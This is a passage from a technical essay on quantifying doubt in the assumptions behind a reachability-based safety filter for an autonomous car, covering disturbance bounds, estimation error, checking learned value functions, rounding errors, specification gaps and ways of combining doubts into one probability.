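Fiedler and colleagues propose relying on a limit on slope instead. Suppose the residual measured at 15 metres per second is 0.3, accurate to 0.05, and cannot change by more than 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. It is then at most 0.55 at 17 metres per second, but it could be 0.65 at 18, which is above the limit, so the team has to gather data there too. This example varies only speed; a real residual depends on all eight state variables and needs far more data. The slope limit is still an assumption, but an engineer can argue about it from physics or a detailed simulation,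 which is hard to do for a norm.

Conformal prediction assumes less about the disturbance. It ranks past errors and sets the bound at a high rank that new errors rarely exceed. It requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) uses it on a seven-jointed robot arm to bound how fast the disturbance can change. The method calculates this bound from a sliding window of the most recent residuals. If a person pushes the arm after a quiet spell, the window contains only quiet readings, so the bound is too small for the push. The coverage also applies only to single time steps. The controller runs 1,000 times a second, so a 99% bound allows about ten misses every second.

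Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, calibrate over whole trajectories instead. They work with world models, neural networks that compress camera images into a short code and predict how the code will change. These models have no wind or friction term to bound, so they treat a change to the prediction itself as the disturbance. The disturbance set contains every alternative prediction that is close enough to the network's own and resembles the training data. To define close enough, they find the worst prediction error in each of a set of recorded trajectories and choose a threshold that only a small share of these worst errors exceed. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the recorded ones, all its errors stay below the threshold with the chosen probability.

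A filter built with this set cut a real robot arm's failure rate from 44% to 13%. The remaining failures show how much the calibration leaves out. The calibration compares predictions with codes taken from images, so it cannot cover anything the cameras miss, and it does not test whether the filter's value function is right.

The same idea applies to the car. The team can set the bound at the largest residual seen in 300 sessions. If past and future sessions are exchangeable, the largest residual across these and the next 100 sessions is equally likely to come from any of the 400, so it comes from the first 300 with probability $300/400$. The bound therefore holds for the next 100 sessions with a probability of at least 75%, almost exactly the figure from the clean record, but without a prior. To get a higher probability from the same 300 sessions, the team must set the bound well above the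 largest residual it has seen and argue that residuals between that value and the bound are rare. That argument requires a physical limit or an assumption about how quickly large residuals become rare.

### A model that was wrong while the car stayed safe

The gap of 3.22 metres per second squared between the car's measured and modelled accelerations comes from the sessions with the autonomous racing controller. Sahin and colleagues compared the accelerations for three value functions trained on different tracks, and the largest gaps for the other two were 2.91 and 1.92. All three used the same vehicle model, so the differences presumably come from how the car drove in each session. The largest gap was close to the direction in which cornering loads the tyres on the anticlockwise oval. Over much of the range the real car accelerated less than the model predicted, but near the limit of grip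 it accelerated more.

The friction the team assumed allows about 9 metres per second squared of acceleration in total, so a gap of 3.22 is more than a third of what the tyres can provide. If the team had scored $A_1$ by whether the car left the corridor, it would still have recorded only successes. The perfect-oracle premise applies here too, so a test of $A_1$ has to check the residual. Staying in the corridor is instead evidence about how often a false assumption leads to harm.

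The gap does not translate directly into a doubt, because it compares the outlines of two sets of accelerations rather than the measured and predicted values at the same moment. Its sign also matters, because tyres that grip better than the model predicts usually leave room to spare. In Sahin and colleagues' simulations, however, badly misjudging friction in either direction put the car outside the corridor.

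The team can widen the tolerance in $A_1$ until the measured residuals fit and then recompute the value function, but the car will need more room to stop a drift. On a straight, stopping a sideways drift of 2 metres per second takes 0.22 metres with 9 metres per second squared available, and 0.35 metres after subtracting 3.22. In a corner, where turning already uses most of the tyres' grip, the subtraction adds far more distance and might leave no safe states at racing speed. To keep the narrow tolerance, the team would need a better tyre model.

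### A filter that allows for estimation error

In the sideways example, with $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and a drift of 2 metres per second, the car needs 0.67 metres to stop. If the estimated gap is 0.8 metres and the true gap is 0.6, the filter computes a value of $+0.13$ and lets the driver continue. The true value is $-0.07$, so the car can no longer stop in time. A fixed margin helps only until new measurements move the estimate, because a few corrections in the wrong direction can use it up even if the filter works correctly.

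Paudel and Borquez build the estimator into the reachability problem. Their method has three parts.

1. The state grows to include the estimate and its covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how large the estimation errors are likely to be and in which directions.
2. The surprise in each measurement, the difference between what the sensor reads and what the estimator predicted, becomes a second disturbance. The worst case may choose any surprise up to $\kappa$ standard deviations, where $\kappa$ is a number the designer picks.
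3. The failure set grows with the uncertainty. If $l(\hat p)$ is the margin at the estimated position $\hat p$, the new margin is

$$l(\hat p) - \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$ is the standard deviation of the position error in its worst direction. With $\kappa = 3$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a car that appears to be 1 metre inside the line counts as 0.7 metres inside it.

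The value function for this larger problem accounts for both the current size of the uncertainty and how it will develop. Paudel and Borquez tested it in three simulations: a vehicle evading a pursuer whose position it can only estimate, a quadrotor passing an obstacle in worst-case wind, and a simple car steering round an obstacle while driving away from the beacon used to locate it. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, with $\kappa = 3$ throughout. The fixed-margin ranges cover two margin sizes and, in the pursuit, three levels of initial uncertainty.

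| Simulation | Ordinary filter | Ordinary filter with fixed margin | Paudel and Borquez's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 24.3–30.4% | 4.1–10.7% | 0.1–2.5% |
| Quadrotor | 70.8% | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| Car | 61.3% | 0–0.15% | 0% |

A large enough fixed margin also prevented every collision in the last two simulations, so the new filter's advantage there was that it interfered less with driving. In the car simulation, the filter with the larger fixed margin intervened in 49% of time steps and the new one in 29%. In the pursuit, the new filter was safer than either margin but intervened in 91 to 100% of runs. Its unsafe region was on average 14 to 37 times as large as the ordinary one, partly because Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the sensors very noisy.

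Each zero comes from 2,000 runs without a collision. For each, the earlier formula for clean records gives a 95% chance that the next 100 runs will also be free of collisions, provided they use the same simulator and the same distribution of starting states and noise.

The method moves the doubt in $A_3$ from the size of the error to the honesty of the covariance. Paudel and Borquez prove their guarantee for an estimator whose errors follow a bell curve with exactly the covariance it reports, or with a smaller one. For errors in two dimensions, the probability that the vehicle is clear of failure at a given instant is at least

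$$1 - e^{-\kappa^2/2},$$

which is 0.989 for $\kappa = 3$ and 0.865 for $\kappa = 2$. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, a nominal $\kappa$ of 3 is really 1.5, and the bound drops to 0.675. Satellite positioning can go wrong in this way, because a signal reflected from a building may shift the position for many seconds without any increase in the reported uncertainty.

### From one instant to a whole run

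The 0.989 holds at each instant, not over a whole run. With a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 independent instants, the chance of at least one failure during the run is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. If the instants are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 1%, when one error persists through the entire run and all 100 instants fail together, to 100%, when no two instants fail in the same run. The pursuit simulation shows the effect on a small scale. With the lowest initial uncertainty, 2.5% of runs ended in a collision, although the theorem allows at most 1.1% at any instant. Errors in the learned value function may also have contributed.

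One remedy is to lower the chance of failure at each instant, since the chance of a failure somewhere in the run cannot exceed the sum of these chances. To keep the total below 1% over 100 instants, each may contribute 0.01%, which requires $\kappa \approx 4.3$. Sahin and colleagues' car receives 200 position estimates a second, or about 3,600 in an 18-second lap, so the same 1% limit over a lap requires $\kappa \approx 5.1$. A bell curve produces errors beyond that level once in 360,000 readings, but engineers rarely have evidence that real sensor errors follow a bell curve so far from the centre.

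The other remedy is to measure whole sessions from the start, as Seo and Bajcsy do with trajectories. The team records the largest position error in each session and compares it with the 0.1-metre limit in $A_3$, so one bad reading fails the session. Because the session is the unit of observation, dependence between instants no longer matters, though dependence between sessions still does. The number of sessions also matters, since the formula $(n+1)/(n+101)$ applies here as well. The test also needs a reference much more accurate than the satellite and inertial system it checks, such as surveyed cameras beside the track. Without one, the team can only compare the estimate with itself, and a system whose antenna is mounted 15 centimetres from where the software places it would pass every session.

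## Estimating the assumptions that ordinary running does not test: numerics, specification and the list itself

A car can complete hundreds of sessions without entering a state where its stored value function has the wrong sign. It can also stay inside the corridor in every session even though the specification omits a harm that eventually occurs. Evidence about the numerics ($A_4$), the specification ($A_5$) and the completeness of the list must therefore come mostly from proofs, simulations, reviews and the track record of other systems.

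### Why a convergent solver gives no error bound

A typical convergence theorem for a grid solver with spacing $h$ bounds the error by $Ch$, where the constant $C$ depends on the shape of the true value function, which nobody knows before solving the problem. At a spacing of 0.1 metres, the bound is 2 centimetres if $C = 0.2$ and half a metre if $C = 5$, and an engineer can't tell from the theorem which applies. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, point out that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be, and that creases in the value function cause errors even in high-order schemes.

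The usual check is to halve the grid spacing and solve again. If the value at some state changes by 0.04 metres and the error is proportional to the spacing, the finer grid's value there is still wrong by about 0.04 metres. A filter that intervenes at $V = 0.1$ then has a margin larger than the error. But errors become proportional to the spacing only once the grid is fine enough to represent the relevant details of the problem. A pole 4 centimetres thick can stand between the points of a 25-centimetre grid and also between those of a 12.5-centimetre grid, so the two solutions can agree even though both are wrong.

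### Why a learned value function needs checking

A neural network has no spacing to halve. DeepReach, a widely used training method, instead tests the network against the differential equation that the true value function satisfies. Wherever the true value is below the present margin, the quantity

$$r = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - \max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

should be zero. Here $\tau$ is the time remaining and $\nabla V$ is the slope of $V$ across the states. If $r$ is positive, the network's value falls along the car's path even when the control does its best, so the network has overstated the margin that the control can keep. DeepReach penalises positive and negative values of $r$ equally, and only on average over random points. A low average allows a large error at a particular state, and the error can be on the unsafe side.

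*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on a problem small enough for a grid solver to supply the right answer. One aircraft must avoid another that is trying to hit it. The problem has three state variables in relative coordinates and six in absolute ones. DeepReach's value was too high at 34% of states in the three-variable version and 53% in the six-variable version. Most of these errors did not change the value's sign. Of the truly unsafe states, the network marked only 0.2% and 1.2% as safe, respectively.

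Collisions were far more common than one would expect from those percentages. Givens and colleagues used each network as a filter and started every run from a state that the grid solver had confirmed to be safe.

| Problem and pursuer | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, steers at the aircraft | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Three variables, learned worst case | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
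| Six variables, steers at the aircraft | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Six variables, learned worst case | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

A likely reason is that a filter doesn't intervene until $V$ reaches zero, which is where the sign errors are. The filter also takes its evasive command from the slope of $V$, which can be wrong even where the sign of $V$ is right.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, found a reason to expect errors on the unsafe side in particular. A true value function has creases, for instance where passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right. The function has no slope on a crease, so the equation cannot be tested there, and several functions may satisfy it everywhere else. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbance, every such function lies on or above the true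 value. Even a network with a perfect training score could therefore overestimate safety.

Both groups respond by training the network towards a subsolution, a function that stays at or below the true value wherever it marks a state as safe. A subsolution must never exceed the margin $l$, and $r$ must never be positive where the function marks a state as safe. The network can meet the first condition by construction, because its output is the margin minus a positive amount, but it is only trained towards the second. ConDR's value was at or below the true one at 96% of states in the three-variable problem and 99% in the six-variable one. Jang and Xiao's network had no collisions in nine simulated obstacle layouts but failed in more crowded ones, and they don't claim that it is formally sound.

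The car's network learned from the step-by-step recursion for $V$ rather than from this equation, so these results don't apply to it directly. But it has the same basic weakness, because its training reduced errors across many sampled states, while the filter needs the right sign at whichever state the car is in.

### Bounds that a solver can prove

A limit on $r$ gives a limit on the error in $V$. Suppose $r$ never exceeds $\delta$ anywhere and the network's value never exceeds the margin. Under the best control, the network's value can then fall by at most $\delta$ per second, so over a period $T$ it overstates the true value by at most $\delta T$. An engineer can restore safety by making the filter intervene at $V = \delta T$ instead of zero. For a 12-second period like the car's, a $\delta$ of 0.05 metres per second narrows the corridor by 0.6 metres on each side.

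The hard part is showing that $\delta$ bounds $r$ everywhere in the region. Givens and colleagues estimated $\delta$ from 200,000 random points, using a value slightly above the 99th percentile. They have 99.9% confidence that $r$ is below this value on 99% of the region, but it could be any size on the other 1%, so they do not call the result a formal certificate.

Solanki and colleagues do obtain one by giving the network's formula to a solver that searches the whole continuous region for a point where the equation error exceeds a limit. If the solver rules out such a point, the limit is proved. They first certified a total error limit of 0.30, which took 23 minutes. When they tried 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After retraining the network near that point, they certified 0.27 and then 0.243, the latter in about an hour and a half, but could go no lower. The system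 had two state variables and the network had 16 neurons. They acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network, so the eight-state car is far too large for this method.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) got further with a small race car by simplifying the question. They fixed one backup steering policy and trained a second neural network to imitate how the car moves under it. A solver then proved that no state marked safe leads, in one step, to a state marked unsafe. The car broke no safety constraint on a previously unseen real circuit. But the theorem assumes that the second network matches the car's true motion exactly at every state marked safe. An assessor can therefore lower the doubt in $A_4$ but has to raise the doubt in the model-class assumption $A_1$.

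### Checking a value function by sampling

For larger systems, engineers run simulations. Lin and Bansal (2023) describe the procedure in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*.

1. Take the region that the network marks as safe.
2. Draw $N$ states from it at random, independently of one another.
3. Simulate the system from each state, using the network's own safety commands, and count the number $k$ of runs that fail.
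4. Choose a small number $\beta$ and find an $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if a share $\varepsilon$ of the region were unsafe. Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the region is unsafe. The share $\varepsilon$ is a property of the region, while $\beta$ accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

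With no failures the formula reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$. For three vehicles avoiding one another, a problem with nine state variables, Lin and Bansal sampled 3,684,118 states. With $\beta = 10^{-16}$, the formula then gives $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. But they had to shrink the region to 56% of the state space to eliminate failures. Tolerating some failures let them extend it to 81%, but raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.00026.

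The formula above comes from scenario optimisation, a method for choosing designs from random samples. Lin and Bansal also derive a bound by applying conformal prediction to the simulated outcomes, and prove that the two bounds are identical. Reporting both therefore gives no more confidence than reporting one.

The check's simulator uses the same equations as the value function, so the result is no evidence about $A_1$. Lin and Bansal ran it without disturbance and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Sahin and colleagues write that such sampling guarantees usually apply to one fixed problem and would need extra work to cover a network like theirs, which has adjustable settings.

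Randomly drawn states also differ from the states a car reaches when someone drives it. Suppose that 0.026% of the region is unsafe and that all the unsafe states lie in a thin layer next to the boundary. If that layer makes up 1% of the region, 2.6% of its states are unsafe, and a professional driver told to leave the corridor will spend much of the session in that layer.

For the car, the strict form of $A_4$ requires that the stored value is never positive where the true value is not. Probably no learned function meets this requirement. A weaker form is enough, namely that the filter as programmed keeps the car inside the corridor in the 100 sessions if $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ hold. The team can test this by simulating whole sessions with the real filter code, aggressive drivers and disturbances as large as $\mathcal{D}$ allows. The first three assumptions then hold by construction, so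 any departure from the corridor counts against $A_4$. By the formula for clean records, $n$ clean simulated sessions leave a doubt of $100/(n+101)$ for the next 100. Reaching the 0.005 in the worked example takes about 19,900 clean sessions, which is feasible on a computer but not on a skidpad. The figure is only as good as the simulated drivers and disturbances, since a search for the worst disturbance can miss it.

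### Rounding errors in verified networks

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic. Computers round, however, and the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In single precision, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ and then subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested several leading verification programs and found that none was sound for networks as deployed. They built their test networks to exploit these rounding effects, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how often they happen.

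*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether rounding errors can invalidate the guarantees of a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers. Each certificate guarantees that no change to an image smaller than a given radius can alter its classification. The program computes with exact fractions, but the networks it certifies run in floating point. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no test image whose certificate rounding could invalidate. When the same networks ran in half precision, the radii of the false certificates were thousands of times larger. Someone who controls a network's weights can also enlarge the rounding errors until certificates fail at the radii people use.

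An unmodified single-precision network on the car therefore adds very little to the doubt about $A_4$, particularly if the filter intervenes at $V = 0.2$. The doubt should rise if someone compresses the network to a lower precision to make it run faster. An easy test is to compare the network's values at a million states, computed on the car's computer, with the values computed in double precision elsewhere.

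### Specification: the right property for the wrong point

A proof can at most show that a program satisfies its formal specification, and mathematical argument cannot settle whether that specification is useful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones making this point.

Sahin and colleagues used a specification that covers only the car's centre of gravity, so their clean hardware record is no evidence about the full footprint, rollover, overheating or tyre wear. An assessor can reduce the doubt about $A_5$ by assessing the omitted harms one at a time.

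The footprint has a geometric answer. If the axis of the 4.8-by-1.9-metre car from the earlier example makes an angle $\theta$ with the track, the car's outermost corner lies

$$2.4\,|\sin\theta| + 0.95\cos\theta$$

metres to the side of its middle. That is 0.95 metres when the car is straight and 1.71 metres at 20 degrees. In the sessions with a professional driver and clean measurements, sideslip stayed below 6.6 degrees 99.9% of the time. A car travelling parallel to the line at that angle reaches about 1.2 metres to the side. The engineer can subtract the expression from the margin $l$ and recompute the value function, and the guarantee will then cover the bodywork. The centre of gravity of a straight car would have 2.45 metres on each side instead of 3.40.

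Rollover can be assessed with a physical calculation. On flat ground, a car starts to tip when its sideways acceleration exceeds $g$ times half the distance between its left and right wheels, divided by the height of its centre of gravity. With wheels 1.6 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.55 metres high, that is about 1.45 $g$. The 99th percentile of measured acceleration was 0.99 $g$, and the assumed friction allows only 0.92 $g$, so the tyres should slide well before the car tips. The argument fails if the car slides into a kerb, so the site must have no kerbs.

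Tyre wear and overheating are harder to address because both develop over a session and the model has no variable for either. Most of the 5% doubt in the worked example comes from harms like these. Inspections and temperature limits would reduce that doubt more than further work on the value function would.

### Where verified systems have failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three formally verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had verified. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

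Murray's system and Clement and colleagues' system have similar weak points. Rounding makes the network on the hardware differ from the mathematical one, and the proof relies on an imitation of the race car's motion rather than the vehicle itself. For the skidpad car, the equivalent weak point is the code that converts sensor messages into the eight state variables and the filter's output into motor commands. Testers should concentrate on this code, for example by feeding in recorded states whose correct command is known and checking what reaches the motors.

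Computer checking of the proof itself addresses a separate question, whether each step follows from the previous one. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The missing condition that Hirsch and colleagues found in the standard reachability theorem was also minor in practice. An assessor can reasonably assign a small probability to an error in the derivation before a computer check and a negligible one afterwards.

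Machine-checking a proof does not establish that the theorem states what was intended. Murray's theory is machine-checked, but Murray still had to read the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements to make sure they meant what they should. The program used in the experiments is separate, unverified Python code. Similarly, a computer-checked theorem about the car's centre of gravity would still not cover its wheels.

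### Doubt about the list itself

The list of assumptions may be incomplete, and so may the operator's list of harms. This possibility needs its own entry:

- $A_6$, completeness: nothing missing from either list causes an accident during the 100 sessions.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle the same problem with a sideclaim, a statement of the conditions under which a step in a safety case is valid. If a case argues that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with each hazard, the sideclaim is that they have identified every hazard and considered them both singly and in combination. They suggest supporting it with evidence that the developers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. A diligent search can still miss hazards, so this evidence supports a low doubt only if the method has rarely missed them on other systems.

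*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), organises the search around defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. It sorts them into three kinds.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly. Video of a wheel hitting a barrier would rebut the claim that the car is safe.
- An undermining defeater shows that a piece of evidence is false. The trackside cameras that measured the position error may themselves have been misaligned.
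- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence true but breaks the step from it to the claim. All 300 clean sessions may have taken place in warm weather, while the deployment runs into winter.

Undercutting defeaters are the most useful kind for finding missing assumptions, because each one identifies a condition that someone had taken for granted. The timing assumption behind the collisions in Borquez's simulations was one such condition.

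Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence grows as assessors identify and eliminate defeaters. They also accept that the list of defeaters is never complete, because the environment may change or people may use the system in ways nobody imagined. Eliminating nine out of ten defeaters doesn't give 90% confidence, because the tenth could be fatal or trivial and the count leaves out any that nobody thought of.

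Two teams that list assumptions separately can estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 assumptions, the other lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%. If it found 75% of all assumptions, the total is 18 / 0.75 = 24. Together the teams have 23, so about one is missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. One team should therefore include people from outside the project, such as drivers and mechanics.

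An organisation can use its past assessments to estimate the chance that the list omits an important assumption. Suppose that in two of ten similar assessments, an important assumption came to light only after approval. Starting from a uniform prior, the chance of such an omission in the next assessment is $(2+1)/(10+2)$, or 25%. An omitted assumption may still hold, or its failure may do no harm. If an omission has a 20% chance of causing an accident within the 100 sessions, the doubt in $A_6$ is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, as large as the largest doubt in the worked example. The 25% is uncertain because ten assessments are a small sample, and it is more likely to be too low than too high because some omissions in the recent assessments may not have been discovered yet.

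### Asking experts, and checking their answers

The 20% in that calculation is not based on a measured frequency, so someone has to judge it. Expert elicitation collects such judgements in a structured way. Each expert receives the exact statement, with its scope and period, and writes down a probability and the reasons for it before hearing from the others. The experts then compare reasons and may revise their numbers. It helps to ask them first to imagine that the accident has already happened and to explain how, because this can bring out causes that asking for a probability does not.

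Engineering experts can be badly overconfident. In *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven well-known geotechnical engineers how much height could be added to a test embankment before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, since they had the same data and similar training, but safety assessors usually do too.

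Weather forecasters do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that when forecasters gave a certain probability of rain, it rained about that often. Forecasters learn the outcome within a day and make hundreds of forecasts a year. Someone who judges whether a safety assumption holds may wait years to learn the outcome, or never learn it.

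An organisation can create some of this feedback by asking its experts questions that it will soon be able to answer, such as whether the largest residual in next week's sessions will exceed 0.5. If only 80% of the statements that an expert rates 95% likely turn out true, the assessor should enter a doubt nearer 20% than 5% the next time that expert gives 95%. Panels of language models can also supply estimates, and the same scoring applies to them.

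Scoring works for moderate probabilities but not for very small ones. An organisation would need about 600 "99.5% sure" statements from an expert, all with known outcomes and all true, to show at the 95% confidence level that such statements are wrong no more than 0.5% of the time. Hardly any safety assessor has a record like that. A doubt as low as 0.005 therefore has to be based on something other than the expert's word, such as the 19,900 simulated sessions for $A_4$.

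## Combining the estimates into one probability

The guarantee for the car requires all five assumptions to hold over the 100 sessions, so the assessor has to combine the five doubts in the worked example (0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.05) into one. These numbers alone don't determine the combined doubt exactly, because it also depends on how often the assumptions fail together. They do limit it to a range, which is fairly narrow for the car.

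### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

Picture all the ways the 100 sessions could go as a square of area 1. The cases in which assumption $A_i$ fails form a patch of area $d_i$, the doubt in $A_i$. The doubt in the conjunction is the area that the patches cover between them. This is at least the area of the largest patch. It is at most the sum of all the areas, and equals that sum only if no two patches overlap. So

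$$\max_i d_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one assumption fails}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i d_i\Big).$$

These limits, called the Fréchet bounds, are the largest single doubt and the sum of the doubts. For the car, the largest doubt is the 0.05 for the specification, and the sum is 0.115. Confidence that all five assumptions hold is therefore between 0.885 and 0.95.

The probability could be as high as 0.95, if the other four assumptions failed only when the specification also failed, or as low as 0.885, if no two assumptions ever failed together. A lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner is an example of the second case. For each ticket, the claim "this ticket will lose" has a doubt of only 0.001. But exactly one ticket wins, so the failures never coincide and the doubts add up to 1, which means the claim that all the tickets will lose is certainly false.

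The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a more general result, which Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 and Ernest Adams developed. In any valid argument, the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises, so the rule covers the whole step from the assumptions to "no failure". The sum is the best possible bound if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. An unneeded premise raises the bound without making the conclusion less certain, so an assessor should drop any assumption the proof never uses.

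Adams also found a tighter bound for arguments with some redundancy. A premise has weight 1 if the argument fails without it, and weight ½ if it fails only when one particular other premise is missing too. The car with two positioning systems needs at least one accurate system and a correct choice between them. With a doubt of 0.05 in each system and 0.02 in the choice, the plain sum is 0.12, but the weighted sum is $0.025 + 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.07$.

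The completeness assumption $A_6$, that nothing missing from the lists causes an accident, also belongs in the conjunction if the result is meant to cover unlisted causes. The doubt of 0.05 about $A_6$ raises the sum to 0.165 and lowers the guaranteed confidence from 0.885 to 0.835.

### The product and the chain rule

If the five assumptions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of the confidences:

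$$0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.99 \times 0.995 \times 0.95 \approx 0.890.$$

This is only half a percentage point above 0.885, the lower bound from summing the doubts. When doubts are small, the two results differ by roughly the chance that two assumptions fail together, which is tiny under independence. An assessor therefore gains almost nothing here by arguing that the assumptions are independent, and can use the sum instead.

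The chain rule extends the formula for two claims to any number, and it is exact with or without independence:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_5) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1, \dots, A_4).$$

Suppose an assessor thinks that a good vehicle model makes the disturbance bound more likely to hold, and sets $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ to 0.985 instead of 0.97. If nothing else changes, the combined probability rises from 0.890 to 0.903. To choose the value 0.985, the assessor needs a model of what makes the two assumptions fail together.

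The individual confidences restrict the conditional ones to a narrow range. With 0.98 for $A_1$ and 0.97 for $A_2$, the Fréchet bounds require $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ to be between 0.969 and 0.990. An assessor who answers 0.999 has made a mistake, because the probability that both hold would then be 0.979, which is more than the 0.97 for $A_2$ alone. The bounds are therefore a quick check on numbers that experts supply.

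### Why the single estimates usually matter more

If $n$ assumptions are all required and the largest doubt about any one of them is $m$, the total doubt is between $m$ and $nm$. Dependence between the assumptions can therefore change the total by a factor of at most $n$. For the car, the total ranges from 0.05 to 0.115, a factor of 2.3 rather than 5, because the five doubts are unequal.

A single estimate can be wrong by much more. After 300 clean sessions, the two priors considered earlier gave doubts of 0.25 and 0.007 about the disturbance bound. With these figures, the total doubt is about 0.33 or 0.09. So a disagreement about one prior can matter more than anything the team could learn about dependence.

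The sum also shows where more evidence would help most. Halving the doubt in the specification lowers the total from 0.115 to 0.09, while removing the doubt in the numerics lowers it only to 0.11.

Dependence between assumptions matters more when there are many of them. Barrett and colleagues point out that safety arguments are typically large, so small doubts about their parts can add up to a significant doubt about the whole. With 200 required claims and a doubt of 0.005 in each, the Fréchet bounds allow any confidence from 0 to 0.995 that all the claims hold, and assuming independence gives 0.37.

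Dependence also matters more when the guarantee needs only one of several assumptions to hold. The probability that both positioning systems fail is 0.0025 if their failures are independent, but 0.05 if they always fail together. Because the difference is twentyfold, a claim that backup systems fail independently needs its own evidence.

### Other reasons for having several subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the probabilities of the subclaims, or adding up the doubts about them, at every step of a safety case. In December 2025 they withdrew that advice as a general rule. Both calculations reduce confidence at each step up the argument, so confidence in the main claim always comes out very low. Both also ignore why a step has several subclaims, which may be that they cover different situations or that they support the same claim in different ways.

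Their new method starts from concerns, which are scenarios where the main claim is false. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns, and confidence in the main claim is the probability of all the concerns that the subclaims together eliminate. The calculation depends on how the subclaims relate to each other.

- Diverse subclaims support the same claim by different routes. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$.
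- Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem. If 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%.
- A contained subclaim eliminates only concerns that another subclaim already eliminates, so it adds nothing. The result is the largest single confidence.
- Cumulative subclaims build on one another, and all of them are required. The chain rule applies. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a frontier AI calculation by Barrett and colleagues.

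The paper compares the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the chain rule, it uses a confidence of 0.89 in the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 in the third given the first two.

| Calculation | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | $1 - (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2)$ | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | $0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8$ | 0.612 |
| Cumulative (chain rule) | $0.9 \times 0.89 \times 0.95$ | 0.761 |
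| Partitioned, equal weights | $(0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8)/3$ | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weighted | $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.8$ | 0.865 |
| Contained | largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse (product of doubts) | $1 - 0.1 \times 0.15 \times 0.2$ | 0.997 |

(In the weighted average as Bloomfield and Rushby print it, the last two confidences have changed places. The printed terms add up to 0.86, while the order shown here gives the 0.865 they report.)

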